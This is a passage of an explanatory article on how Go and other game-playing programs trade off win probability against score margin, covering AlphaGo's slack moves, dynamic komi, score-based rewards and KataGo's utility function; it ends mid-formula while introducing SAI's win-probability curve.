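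Without such adjustments, a winrate estimates the program's chance of winning against itself. Spight pointed out that this is a weakness because two copies of a program have the same blind spots. A gamble may succeed in self-play because neither copy finds the refutation. The gamble fails against an opponent who does find it, so the winrate was too high.

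## Why do strong Go programs give away points when ahead and play badly when behind?

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, explaining that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not the size of the win, so it takes the path it rates as most certain, "with less risk". Nobody saw such a narrow win in the match against Lee Sedol a year earlier because every game ended in resignation, before the score was counted.

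AlphaGo's training made narrow wins likely because every win earned the same reward, whatever the margin. But avoiding risk explains only some of the points AlphaGo gave away.

### Caution and indifference

Suppose a program is 10 points ahead in the middle of a game. If it plays the largest move on the board, it keeps the 10 points but has a 3% chance of losing a big group and the game. If it defends the group, it gives up 3 points and cuts that chance to 1%. Defending raises its win probability from 97% to 99%, so the program is right to give up points to reduce the variance.

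Now suppose the program is 2.5 points ahead near the end and can calculate every continuation. One move keeps the 2.5 points and another leaves it half a point ahead. Both moves are certain to win, so giving up the 2 points doesn't make the program any safer, but it has no reason to keep them either. The choice then depends on how the program searches. Silver and colleagues describe how, in AlphaGo, a separate network trained to suggest likely moves first assigns each move a probability. The search adds a bonus proportional to that probability to the move's estimated value. When the estimated values are equal, the probabilities determine which move the search visits most.

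AlphaGo's games against itself are the best evidence of indifference to the margin of victory. Michael Redmond, a professional who reviewed them on video, often found the winning side 1.5 or 2.5 points ahead with twenty moves left but only half a point ahead at the end. The careless moves never lost the game. The win was already certain at that stage, so AlphaGo wasn't giving up points to make it safer. The lead stopped shrinking at half a point, which is consistent with indifference because losing another point would have changed the result.

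Spight and Novack argued in the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* about whether people can criticise such moves. Spight's example comes from the fifth game against Lee, where AlphaGo chose an endgame move worth 1 point over a similar one worth 1.25. He called it a misstep rather than a mistake, because it didn't lose the game and may not have lost even a point. But he suspected that the larger move was at least as good whatever the rest of the board looked like. If he was right, choosing the smaller move can't have reduced AlphaGo's risk.

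A program's accuracy depends on whether the result is still open, as a larger set of games shows. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) compared 200 games from computer tournaments with 200 by human professionals, and counted a move as an error if it lost more than 3 points by KataGo's estimate.

| Positions counted | Errors by programs | Errors by professionals |
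|---|---|---|
| All | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Until one side's win probability first passes 90% | 2.1% | 4.4% |

Cerioli and colleagues attribute the difference between the two rows to slack moves by winning programs and hopeless invasions by losing ones, in games that a human would have resigned. The programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so many games were one-sided, with a median final lead of 70.5 points compared with 12.4 for the professionals. The second row also makes the programs look slightly better than they are. Their games stopped being close much sooner, so a larger share of the moves in that row are opening moves, and professionals also make the fewest errors in the opening. The proposed explanation for the slack moves is that they simplify the position and remove risk. An error count can't test that, because an indifferent program would lose points in the same positions.

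### When the wasted points matter

Wasting points is harmless if a program is certain to win, but it can lose the game if that certainty is mistaken. Suppose the program leads by 8 points and rates one of its groups as completely safe, when the group actually has a 5% chance of dying, which would lose it 7 points. With an 8-point lead, the program wins even if the group dies. If it first wastes 2 points elsewhere, it loses whenever the group dies, so its real chance of winning falls from 100% to 95%. Its own estimate stays at 100% because it still rates the group as safe.

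Lightvector, KataGo's author, explained in Spight and Novack's thread that Zen and other programs had lost games after overrating some part of the board. They gave up points they seemed not to need, eventually so many that the misjudged area decided the game. He still thought programmers were right to leave the careless moves alone, because the wasted points lose a game only when the program has also misjudged the board, and correcting the misjudgement prevents the loss with less work. That may be a sensible use of programmers' time, but the problem lasted a long time. Another player in the thread replied that Zen, already as strong as top professionals, had recently lost to the professional Park Junghwan partly for the same reason.

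Slack play also distorts measurements of strength. Okun, reporting from the Ke Jie match for the American Go E-Journal, wrote that DeepMind had found the newest AlphaGo three handicap stones stronger than the version that beat Lee. Handicap stones are free moves that the weaker player gets at the start. DeepMind warned that a three-stone gap between versions of AlphaGo might not be equivalent to a three-stone gap between humans. Professionals suggested that this is because a version that receives three stones starts far ahead, plays slack moves, and gives its opponent many chances to catch up.

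### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo had won the first three games of the 2016 match and was doing well in the fourth until it answered Lee's unexpected move 78 with a mistake. WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis's report that the value network gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that this estimate "dived" at move 87. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond went over the game afterwards and became convinced that Lee's move didn't actually work. So AlphaGo lost its advantage through an ordinary misjudgement, made while its value network still rated it the favourite.

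The strange moves came once the estimate had fallen. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf (2016) points to moves 87 and 161, both threats that Lee could easily refute. Such threats lose points or use up opportunities that might have been useful later. Kierulf attributes the two moves to the way tree search averages its results. AlphaGo could find the correct reply to its threat, but its search also visited some replies that ignored the threat, and those visits counted towards the average.

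Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose AlphaGo is losing, and an ordinary move leaves it with a 5% chance of winning. A threat leaves it with 3% if the opponent answers correctly and 90% if the opponent plays elsewhere. If 95% of the visits go to the correct answer and 5% to other replies, the search rates the threat at

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 90% = 7.35%

The threat now looks better than the ordinary move, although it is worse if the opponent answers it. The same habit does little harm when the program is already winning, because an ignored threat then adds much less. If the ordinary move is worth 60%, and the threat is worth 58% when answered and 95% when ignored, a 5% chance of being ignored gives the threat an average of 59.85%, so AlphaGo plays the ordinary move.

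More search reduces the error because a larger share of the visits goes to the best reply. In the losing position, the threat's estimated value falls below the ordinary move's once fewer than about 2.3% of visits go to bad replies.

A good gamble also depends on the opponent replying badly, but it differs from the worthless threat in how likely that bad reply is. In the example, the search tries a bad reply 5% of the time, regardless of how often Lee Sedol would play one. If he would ignore the threat once in a thousand games, it is really worth 3.1%. A complicated move might instead be worth 2% against the correct reply and 60% against any other. If even a strong opponent goes wrong one time in ten, that move is worth 7.8%, and the trailing player should choose it. A search that happened to give bad replies a tenth of its visits would also rate the move at 7.8%, which is hardly different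 from the rating the worthless threat received.

Kierulf suggests that when the only question is whether the opponent will answer a threat, the program should use the value after the best reply instead of an average. This would stop the bad threats, but if applied to every move, it would also stop the good gamble, which is worth only 2% against the best reply. To play the good gamble without the bad threats, a program needs to estimate how likely this opponent is to make the mistake each move relies on.

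### Saturation

Go programs were known to play badly when losing long before AlphaGo. *MCTS with Information Sharing* (Baudiš, 2011) describes the problem in Pachi, Baudiš's open-source Go program, which evaluated positions by playing thousands of partly random games to the end. When nearly all of these simulated games are wins, or nearly all are losses, a good move changes the proportion very little and random noise can hide the change, an effect called *saturation*.

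To see how severe the problem is in the normal model from earlier, suppose the change in score over the rest of the game has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the program compares a good move with one that is 2 points worse. The last column gives the number of simulations each move needs before the difference between the two moves is twice its standard error.

| Lead after the good move | Win probability, good move | Win probability, worse move | Simulations needed per move |
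|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 42.1% | about 310 |
| 20 | 97.7% | 96.4% | about 1,300 |
| 30 | 99.87% | 99.74% | about 10,700 |
| 40 | 99.997% | 99.993% | about 250,000 |

A program that is far behind needs even more simulations, about 18,500 per move when it trails by 30 points and about 540,000 when it trails by 40.

Faster computers can run more simulations, but that doesn't remove a systematic error. Lightvector compared the simulated games to very fast games between drunk players of middling strength, and thought this bias mattered far more than sampling noise. Suppose the simulations overrate a move by half a percentage point. In a level game, that error is much smaller than the difference of 7.9 percentage points between the two moves in the table. When the program is 30 points behind, the difference is only about 0.07 percentage points, so it will choose the overrated move.

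Baudiš describes the result in handicap games. A strong human who is far behind plays patiently and waits for mistakes, whereas in an even game the same person would set up complications that are hard to calculate. A program that searches for the highest win rate should ideally find a trap, but it tends to find the move that its simulations misjudge most, which the opponent can easily refute. When far ahead, the program neglects the safety of its stones and gets into dangerous fights, so saturation can lead it to take more risks as well as give away points.

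### Dynamic komi

Win probability is most informative when the game is close, so a program that is far ahead or behind can search as though the score were even. This technique is called *dynamic komi*. If the program is 30 points behind, it searches as though komi gave it 30 extra points. A 2-point mistake then lowers its estimated win probability by about 8 percentage points instead of 0.07. According to Baudiš, Go players had been proposing the technique for years, but most programmers distrusted it because it deliberately introduces errors into the search.

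Baudiš tested three ways of choosing the adjustment:

- The *linear* method is for handicap games. It charges the side with the handicap about 7 points per stone at the start and reduces this steadily to zero by move 200. With six stones, the charge is 42 points at first and 21 at move 100.
- The *score-based* method moves komi by the average score of recent simulations, with much smaller changes late in the game.
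- The *value-based* method tries to keep the program's win rate between 45% and 50%. Below 45% it gives the program one more imaginary point, and above 50% it takes one away.

Late in a game, one point of komi can swing the win rate from high to low, so the value-based method could flip its adjustment back and forth. Baudiš therefore added a ratchet. If a handicap the program has imposed on itself pushes its win rate below 45%, the program never imposes one that large again. He also capped the imaginary help at 30 points and removed it for the last 5% of the game so that the program could resign lost games.

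In even games, Pachi with the value-based method beat ordinary Pachi 54.2% of the time when each had 3.6 minutes per game, and 59.4% with 20 minutes. Against GNU Go, an older program that used traditional search, Pachi won 29.0% of games with the method and 27.3% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. The score-based version won 46% of its games against ordinary Pachi. Gains were larger in handicap games. The value-based method helped Pachi both when it gave stones and when it received them, while the linear method helped only when it received them.

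Dynamic komi also changes the program's objective. A program that is 30 points behind and gives itself 30 points is maximising its chance of losing by less than 30. Its expected margin after the adjustment is about zero, and at zero it isn't worth giving up any points for extra variance. While the adjustment lasts, the program therefore plays almost as if it were maximising its expected score, and it passes up sound gambles along with hopeless threats. This does little harm early in a game, when extra variance isn't worth much, but a lot near the end, which is a good reason to phase the adjustment out.

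### One network, 41 values of komi

Kierulf, whose SmartGo used dynamic komi, didn't expect it to work for AlphaGo. AlphaGo's value network had been trained to predict the winner at one fixed komi and couldn't predict the winner at another.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, removed this obstacle with a network that gives 41 win probabilities at once, for every komi from −12.5 to 27.5. One finished game provides all 41 training answers. If Black ends with 3 more points than White before komi, the game is a win for Black at every komi below 3 and a loss at every komi above it. In one position from such a game, the network gave Black these chances:

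| Komi | −3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's win probability | 80.1% | 67.9% | 51.2% | 34.0% | 20.5% |

The usual komi is 7.5 under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese rules. This difference caused trouble when a version of Zen trained for 7.5 lost a tournament game to the professional Mi Yuting, played with a komi of 6.5. Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a position where Black can finish exactly 7 points ahead. At a komi of 6.5, Black's best moves win by half a point, but a network trained for 7.5 gives every move a win probability near 0%, so it can't help distinguish the winning moves from the losing ones.

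Wu and colleagues put the new network into their program, CGI, and played 500 even games against a version with an ordinary value network. The new version won 67.6%. It also predicted who would own each point of the board at the end, so the 41 outputs account for only part of the improvement. A version with only the 41 outputs won 60.4%. The network improved because it learned more from each game, not because of dynamic komi. A win by 1 point and a win by 15 give an ordinary value network the same training label, but they give different labels across the 41 values of komi.

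The network also made dynamic komi faster. CGI could look up the komi that would bring its win rate back to between 45% and 55%, instead of changing komi by one point and searching again. It then applied only a fraction of the change, and that fraction shrank as the game went on. The table shows CGI's wins over an older version of itself, in sets of 250 games. In the handicap games, CGI gave its opponent the stones, so it started behind.

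| Stones given | No dynamic komi | Value-based | Score-based | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| 1 | 74.0% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 38.0% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 9.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% |

The differences in even games are too small to mean anything. With three or four handicap stones, the new method clearly helped CGI, but so did the score-based method, which had made Pachi weaker. The value-based method, which had worked best for Pachi, did not help CGI, probably because adjusting komi one point at a time was too slow for a network that responded so sharply to it. The technique helps programs that are far behind, but which version works best depends on how the program evaluates positions.

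### Missing the best move in solved games

Nobody can know exactly how often a Go program misses the best move, because nobody can solve the full game. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used AlphaZero's method to train small programs on Connect Four and Chomp, two games that a computer can solve exactly. The programs were rewarded only for the result of each game. In Chomp, players take turns biting a rectangle out of a grid, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses.

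The Connect Four program chose a best move 78.5% of the time and never played a perfect game in 60 attempts. On average, its first miss came around the second move of the game. Some of these misses reflect the same indifference that AlphaGo showed. The solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move that wins a little later counts as a miss, even though both moves earn the same reward.

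Indifference can't explain the failures in Chomp, where the solver checks only whether a move keeps a winning position. The program's moves did so 60.9% of the time on a 9-by-10 board and 47.4% on a 10-by-11 board, and its other moves turned wins into losses. Part of the trouble may be that the programs train on games that contain their own mistakes. In Connect Four, the player to move still won 14.4% of the time from positions that the solver rated as lost, because the other copy of the program failed to take advantage, and training then labels those positions as wins.

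When Kong and colleagues also trained the programs on the solver's choices, the Chomp program played all 60 games perfectly on the larger board. The Connect Four program improved to 84.9% but still played no perfect game. Kong and colleagues warn against generalising from these two small games, with three training runs each. KataGo, whose reward includes some weight for points, also threw away won positions in Husna and Müller's endgame puzzles, so a program can miss exact play even when its reward isn't purely win/loss. Neither Connect Four nor Chomp has a score, so these experiments can't test whether a reward for points would have helped.

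## What happens if a program is rewarded for its score?

The obvious remedy for a program that wastes points because they earn it nothing is to reward it for points. Its value network would then learn to predict the final margin, and its search would look for the move with the largest expected margin. In Go, this could also help with handicap games and unfamiliar values of komi. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* points out that programs trained only to win are also less useful for teaching, since a student may want to know which of two winning moves is better.

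Most developers of strong programs have kept the win/loss reward anyway. Morandin, Amato and colleagues, in *SAI*, explain why with an argument about averages.

### A small chance of a huge win

Suppose a program has a quiet move that wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by 1.5 points. It can also attack a large group. The attack wins by 60.5 points if it works, which happens 10% of the time, and loses by 5.5 points if it fails. The average margins are

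quiet move: 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 1.5 = +0.4

attack: 0.10 × 60.5 − 0.90 × 5.5 = +1.1

A program that maximises its average margin attacks, and wins 10% of its games instead of 95%.

If the attack really works 10% of the time, the program has calculated correctly and its designer has given it the wrong goal. But the 10% may instead be an error in the search. Suppose the attack fails against one correct reply, which a strong opponent will always find. The attack is then worth −5.5 points, but Monte Carlo tree search also includes its visits to other replies in the average, which probably caused AlphaGo's pointless threats against Lee Sedol. When the search averages scores, the attack looks better than the quiet move once about 9% of the visits go to wrong replies, compared with more than 95% when it averages wins and losses.

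In AlphaGo's search, a visit to a bad reply by the opponent could add at most one win. If a program averages score margins instead, larger captures in the search add more points, so a few visits to absurd replies can outweigh many visits to sensible ones.

### Leela Zero Score

*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* reports a direct test of a score reward. The experimenters trained a version of Leela Zero, an open-source program that copies AlphaGo Zero's method, to predict the final margin instead of the winner. They scaled the margin to lie between −1 and +1. This version, called Leela Zero Score, played on a 9-by-9 board with a komi of 7.5.

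In each training cycle, the current network played 2,000 games against itself and a new network learned from the results. The new network replaced the current one if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them. The whole run used 1.4 million self-play games, or about 700 cycles.

Leela Zero Score learned to play proper Go, but not very well. It lost 14 of 15 games against a strong amateur, who also studied its style. It did not sacrifice stones to improve its chances of winning, and it overreached in balanced positions. Both errors fit the argument about averages, because a sacrifice can lower the average margin while making a win safer, and an overambitious invasion can raise the average margin while making a loss more likely.

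The experimenters then compared it with SAI, a modified Leela Zero that learns from wins and losses. They measured strength in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A player that wins a share p of its games is rated 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points above its opponent. The last column of the table shows this difference for each result.

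| Rating of the SAI opponent | Games won by Leela Zero Score | Rating this implies |
|---|---|---|
| about 2000 | 98.5% | about 2730 |
| about 2500 | 92.5% | about 2940 |
| about 3000 | 48.0% | about 2990 |
| about 3500 | 15.5% | about 3210 |

A SAI run of comparable length ended about 1,500 points higher. The gap opened within the first 200,000 games and then stayed roughly constant. More training probably wouldn't have closed it, because enlarging the network after 900,000 games brought no clear improvement over the next 400,000.

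By the Elo formula, a 1,500-point gap means Leela Zero Score would beat the best SAI network about once in 5,600 games. That figure is an extrapolation, and there is reason to distrust it. If a single rating described the program's strength, the last column of the table would be the same in every row, but it rises by almost 500 points. Leela Zero Score did worse against weak opponents, and better against strong ones, than any single rating predicts. It was still clearly much weaker than SAI.

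### How much can one run show?

The experiment shows that this program, trained this way, became a weak player. It is less clear how much of the weakness came from the reward.

The score reward was tried only once, while SAI needed several attempts to work. Morandin and colleagues report that SAI's first runs on a 7-by-7 board failed to match ordinary Leela Zero, and that the turning point was the ninth run, when they simplified one of the training rules. If they had stopped after one run, they might have concluded that SAI's method didn't work either.

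Leela Zero Score also kept settings suited to a win/loss target, such as the size of the search's bonus for seldom-tried moves. On a 9-by-9 board with a komi of 7.5, the largest possible margin is 88.5 points. If that margin counts as 1, a 2-point mistake changes the value by about 1% of its range. In the normal model used earlier, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same mistake in a level game lowers the win probability by about 8 percentage points. A bonus that suits win probabilities could therefore be far too large for scaled margins. The search would then spend more visits on bad moves, and those visits are what make averaging margins dangerous.

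Each new Leela Zero Score network learned to predict margins, but it had to win games to replace the previous one. This rule may have helped the program by rejecting networks that had become too greedy. It may also have held the program back if it kept rejecting networks that were getting better at predicting margins but didn't win enough games.

Finally, SAI differs from Leela Zero Score in more than its reward. Its network learns from games played at many values of komi and predicts a win probability for each. The comparison therefore doesn't show how an ordinary win/loss program would have done with the same number of games. None of these problems makes it likely that a pure score reward would have matched SAI, since a gap of 1,500 points is very large. But we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap would remain after careful tuning, or whether it would be the same on a full-sized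 board.

### What the margin can teach

The main argument for a score reward is that a margin carries more information than a result. In the saturation example from the previous section, the two moves are 2 points apart and the standard deviation is 10 points. With n simulations of each move, the standard error of the difference between their average margins is 10 × √(2/n). For the difference to be twice its standard error, n has to be 200, regardless of who is ahead.

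| Lead after the better move | Simulations per move, comparing wins | Simulations per move, comparing margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 310 | 200 |
| 20 | about 1,300 | 200 |
| 30 | about 10,700 | 200 |
| 40 | about 250,000 | 200 |

The margin is only slightly more informative than the win or loss in a level game, but in a one-sided game it is the only practical way to tell a good move from a bad one. Handicap games start out one-sided, and many of the positions that students want explained are one-sided too. So are many positions from early in training, when a program's games against itself are full of blunders.

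This is an argument for learning from the score, but it doesn't show that the program should maximise it. Wu and colleagues' network learned from margins and became stronger while still playing to win.

### Score rewards without averaging

If averaging is the problem, score rewards should work better in a search that doesn't average. *Minimax* search values each position by the best reply, so it would rate the attack in the first example at −5.5 points however many bad replies it searched.

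In *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, Cohen-Solal (2020) trained programs with a minimax search and several different rewards. Three of the games had a score. In Othello and the capturing game Surakarta, the score is the difference in the number of pieces the two sides have at the end. In Amazons, where players try to wall each other in, it is the size of the winner's territory. Cohen-Solal repeated the training 48 times and played the programs against one another. The table gives the share of games each kind of program won against those trained with the other rewards.

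| Game | Rewarded for the result | Rewarded for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | 49.8% | 70.6% |
| Amazons | 36.8% | 67.9% |
| Surakarta | 33.5% | 68.9% |

Of the rewards tested, the score reward did best in all three games. These results come from many more training runs than the Leela Zero Score experiment used, and they support the opposite conclusion.

However, the programs didn't play purely for points. Cohen-Solal added a rule called *completion*, which makes the search compare moves first by whether it has proved a win or a loss, and only then by estimated value. Suppose one move certainly wins by 1 point and another has an estimated value of +20 that the search hasn't proved. A pure score-maximiser takes the second move, while a program with completion takes the first. All the programs in the comparison used this rule, so the score-trained ones switched to playing for the win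 whenever the search could see one. (Completion doesn't help in the middle of a game, when nothing is proved. The network's estimates there are still averages over positions it can't tell apart, and a minimax search inherits them.)

Part of the gain probably comes from having a more detailed reward of any kind. Cohen-Solal also tried a reward that was larger for quicker wins. Across nine games, most of which have no score, programs trained on one form of this reward won 54.9% of their games, compared with 40.3% for programs trained on the result alone. In Othello, though, this reward was no better than the result alone, so the program must have learned something from the margin there that it didn't learn from the length of the game.

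Athénan, the program built on the minimax approach, won 48 gold medals in its first five Computer Olympiads, according to *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025). *Minibal* (2026) reports that Athénan's search still looks first for a guaranteed win and second for a high value. The medals are evidence for the whole system, but they don't show how much the reward contributed, since Athénan also won at games that have no score, such as Hex.

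### A study of Coup

*CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) claims that the reward matters more than the learning algorithm. Huynh trained programs on simulated games of Coup, a card game in which players hold hidden roles, may lie about them, and can challenge each other's claims. The last player with a card left wins.

Huynh compared two ways of learning from records of these games. *Behaviour cloning* imitates the recorded players and uses no reward. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates how much future reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. The DQN's first reward gave points for short-term gains such as coins, plus 1 point whenever the program chose the same action as the recorded player. Its second reward gave 1 point only if the program matched the player's action and that player went on to win.

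| Program | Short-term reward per game | "Winning" reward per game |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | −0.29 | 6.74 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.04 | 3.38 |
| Random choice | −0.60 | 1.32 |

The ranking reversed. Under the second reward, the DQN also beat every hand-written strategy, the best of which scored 3.68. Huynh attributes the outcome to the reward, since "nothing about the network or the data changed".

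The design doesn't support that conclusion. Neither column counts games won. The programs stepped through recorded games, so the next position came from the record whatever move they chose. A program that found a better move than the winner's would have received no reward for it. The two columns also use different standards. In the second column, Huynh scored the DQN on the same reward it had trained on, while the behaviour cloning program had been trained to copy losers as well as winners.

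The amount of training also changed, from 100 games when the DQN had the first reward to 1,000 when it had the second. Under Huynh's settings, a DQN still picks about 60% of its training moves at random after 100 games, so the first version had made little use of what it had learned. Huynh's error analysis is also direct evidence that a high score in this test isn't the same as good play. A player with ten or more coins must launch an attack called a coup, but the DQN chose something else in 151 of 181 such positions.

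Huynh's study shows that a program's ranking can depend on the reward used to judge it. To find out which reward produces more wins, someone would have to train one version of the program on each reward for the same length of time and let them play.

### Winning or points in DouDizhu

*DouZero* (2021) rewarded a program for its score in DouDizhu, a popular Chinese card game. One player, the Landlord, plays against two Peasants, and the first player to run out of cards wins for their side. Four cards of the same rank form a *bomb*, which beats any ordinary combination but doubles the points at stake.

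The researchers trained two versions of the program with the same algorithm. One received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the other received the points it won or lost. They then played each version against DeltaDou, previously the strongest DouDizhu program, and against the other version. The table averages the results over both sides of the game.

| Version | Wins against DeltaDou | Points per game against DeltaDou | Wins against the other version | Points per game against the other version |
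|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to win | 58.6% | +0.15 | 56.2% | −0.07 |
| Trained on points | 52.5% | +0.26 | 43.8% | +0.07 |

Each version was better at what it had been rewarded for. The version rewarded for points lost most of its games against the other but scored slightly more points overall.

This is the clearest evidence that the goal itself makes a difference, apart from any fault in the search. DouZero's network estimates the average reward that follows each possible play, and the program takes the play with the highest estimate. It doesn't look ahead, so bad replies tried during a search can't have distorted those estimates.

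The version trained to win played bombs aggressively, even in games it was going to lose, because doubling the stake didn't affect its reward. The version trained on points held its bombs back, since a bomb in a lost game doubles the loss. So the score reward made the program more cautious in DouDizhu, while Leela Zero Score overreached. Rewarding points leads a program to take more risk where the rules offer large gains for a small average loss, and less where losing carries a large penalty.

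DouDizhu players often play for points, and the second version is the better program for them. *DouZero* recommends choosing the reward to match how the competition keeps score.

### Points as a hint

A program can also learn from points without playing for them. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) tested this in an online strategy game. Two players spread armies across a partly hidden map, and the first to capture the other's general wins. Land and army size work like a running score, but they don't decide the result.

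All the agents in the test received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Half of them also received a hint after every move, equal to the change in a number that measured their lead in land and army. This number is 0 when the players are level and reaches 0.6 when the agent has at least 60% more army and 30% more land. It returns to 0 at the end of the game, so the hints add up to zero if the players started level. An agent that reaches 0.6 and then loses gets +0.6 in hints on the way up, −0.6 on the way down, and −1 for the loss, for a total of −1, the same as for any other loss. The hints therefore give the agent early feedback when it is doing well, without changing which policy is best. Researchers call this *potential-based reward shaping*.

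Straka and colleagues trained four programs with each reward. After 24 hours, the programs with hints led by about 150 Elo points and won 75% of their games against the programs without hints. After 48 hours, the average lead had shrunk to 93 points. In two of the four pairs the programs were level, and in the other two the program with hints led by 152 and 219 points.

For their final program, Straka and colleagues used the win/loss reward alone and roughly ten times as much training. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They suspect that the advantage of hints keeps shrinking with more training, but they didn't train a program with hints for that long, and such a program might have been stronger still. Their result shows that a program can reach superhuman play from wins and losses alone, even when its training games last about 730 turns and give no feedback until the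 end.

Hints may help more when training is short or the game is hard to learn by chance. *IRumAI* (2026) describes a program for Indian rummy and reports that removing a hint based on the penalty points for unmatched cards lowered the program's win rate by up to 4.9 percentage points.

These hints cancel out by the end of the game. Other designers include the margin in the final reward but give it less weight than winning, so a larger win does give the program more reward. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) takes this approach.

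## Can one reward value both winning and the margin?

A program can be rewarded for both winning and scoring points, but its designer has to decide how much win probability a point is worth. The program risks losing games to score more points if they count for too much, and goes back to wasting them if they count for too little.

Researchers have tried three designs. KataGo adds a limited bonus for points to its reward for winning. SAI learns only from wins and losses, but its search can evaluate positions as if the score were closer than it is. The third design bases the reward on how a result compares with other recent results.

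### KataGo's bonus for points

Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the formula for KataGo's reward. (David Wu is the programmer who posts as lightvector.) If x is the final margin, KataGo tries to maximise the average of

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the second is the bonus for points. Arctan is an S-shaped function that is steep near zero and flattens on both sides, so the bonus stays between −c and +c. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's 19-day training run and 0.4 after that. The width of the board, b, controls how quickly the bonus flattens. On a full-sized board, b is 19, so a result 19 points above the centre x₀ earns half the largest possible bonus.

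At the start of each search, KataGo resets the centre, x₀, to the final margin its network predicts from the current position. Points near that margin therefore count most, whether the program is level or far ahead. The table uses a weight of 0.4.

| Final margin | Reward if KataGo expected to finish level | Reward if it expected to win by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −1.21 | −1.29 |
| −0.5 | −1.01 | −1.21 |
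| +0.5 | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| +10 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| +20 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| +40 | 1.29 | 1.21 |

Every win earns more than 0.6 and every loss earns less than −0.6, so no loss can be as good as a win.

During a search, KataGo doesn't know the final margin and has to average over the possibilities. Its network estimates the win probability, which gives the average of the first term. For the second term, the network predicts the mean μ and the variance σ² of the final margin, and KataGo averages the bonus over a normal distribution with those values:

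average bonus = ∫ c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b) · N(x; μ, σ²) dx

KataGo looks up the answer in a precomputed table. The mean here is the average self-play score. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, lightvector says he was nervous about the mathematics of replacing this mean with the lead, which doesn't forecast how the game will end.

The formula implies an exchange rate between points and wins. One percentage point of win probability changes the first term by 0.02. Near the centre, one point of score changes the bonus by 0.4 × 2/(19π), or about 0.0134. KataGo should therefore give up about 0.67 percentage points of win probability to gain one point of score. If the final margin has a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging over the curve, including its flatter parts, lowers this to about 0.56 percentage points.

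### When the bonus changes the move

Three choices from earlier sections show what the bonus does. In the first, KataGo can win for certain by either 2.5 points or half a point. In the second, it is 10 points ahead. It can play the move worth the most points, with a 3% risk of losing a big group, or give up 3 points to defend and cut the risk to 1%. We assume that losing the group means losing the game by 30 points. In the third, a quiet move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by 1.5 points, while an attack wins by 60.5 points 10% of the time and otherwise loses by 5.5. The bonus is centred on 2.5, 10 and 0 points, respectively.

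| Move | Win/loss term | Bonus for points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win by 2.5 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Win by 0.5 | 1.000 | −0.027 | 0.973 |
| Largest move | 0.940 | −0.009 | 0.931 |
| Defend | 0.980 | −0.042 | 0.938 |
| Quiet move | 0.900 | +0.005 | 0.905 |
| Attack | −0.800 | −0.032 | −0.832 |

In the first choice, the bonus makes KataGo favor keeping the 2 points that AlphaGo might have wasted. In the second, KataGo still defends, as a program that played only to win would, but the two moves have similar scores. With the earlier weight of 0.5, the largest move would score slightly higher, 0.929 to 0.927, and KataGo would give up 2 percentage points of win probability to keep 3 points.

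In the third choice, a program trained only on points would wrongly pick the attack, because it has the higher average margin. The bonus favours the quiet move even without the win/loss term, because it counts a win by 60.5 points only about 4.5 times as much as a loss by 5.5, although the win is eleven times as large. Wu chose a curve that flattens so that it would reward likely improvements near the expected score but give little extra for an unlikely huge win.

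The bonus also makes KataGo more selective about gambles when it is behind. In the earlier example, a quiet move loses by 4 points for certain, while a complicated move either wins by 1 or loses by about 22. By Wu's formula, KataGo should choose the complicated move only if it wins at least about 9% of the time. This rules out many pointless threats, but also some gambles that would have won games.

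### How much does the bonus cost?

KataGo became very strong even though its reward included points. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about one-fiftieth of the computation.

Part of that efficiency came from learning to predict the final margin and who would own each point of the board. In two-day test runs, a version without these predictions ended 190 Elo points below the full program. The full program reached the weaker version's final rating in about 60% of the training time. The predictions help because a program that misjudges one corner can learn where its mistake was, instead of learning only that something went wrong.

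But CGI made similar predictions without any reward for points. None of the test runs changed only the weight on points in the reward, so they don't show whether the bonus itself makes KataGo stronger or weaker.

### SAI's curve

SAI has no bonus for points. Morandin and colleagues instead have its network predict how the win probability would change if the player received x extra points:

win probability = 1/(1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

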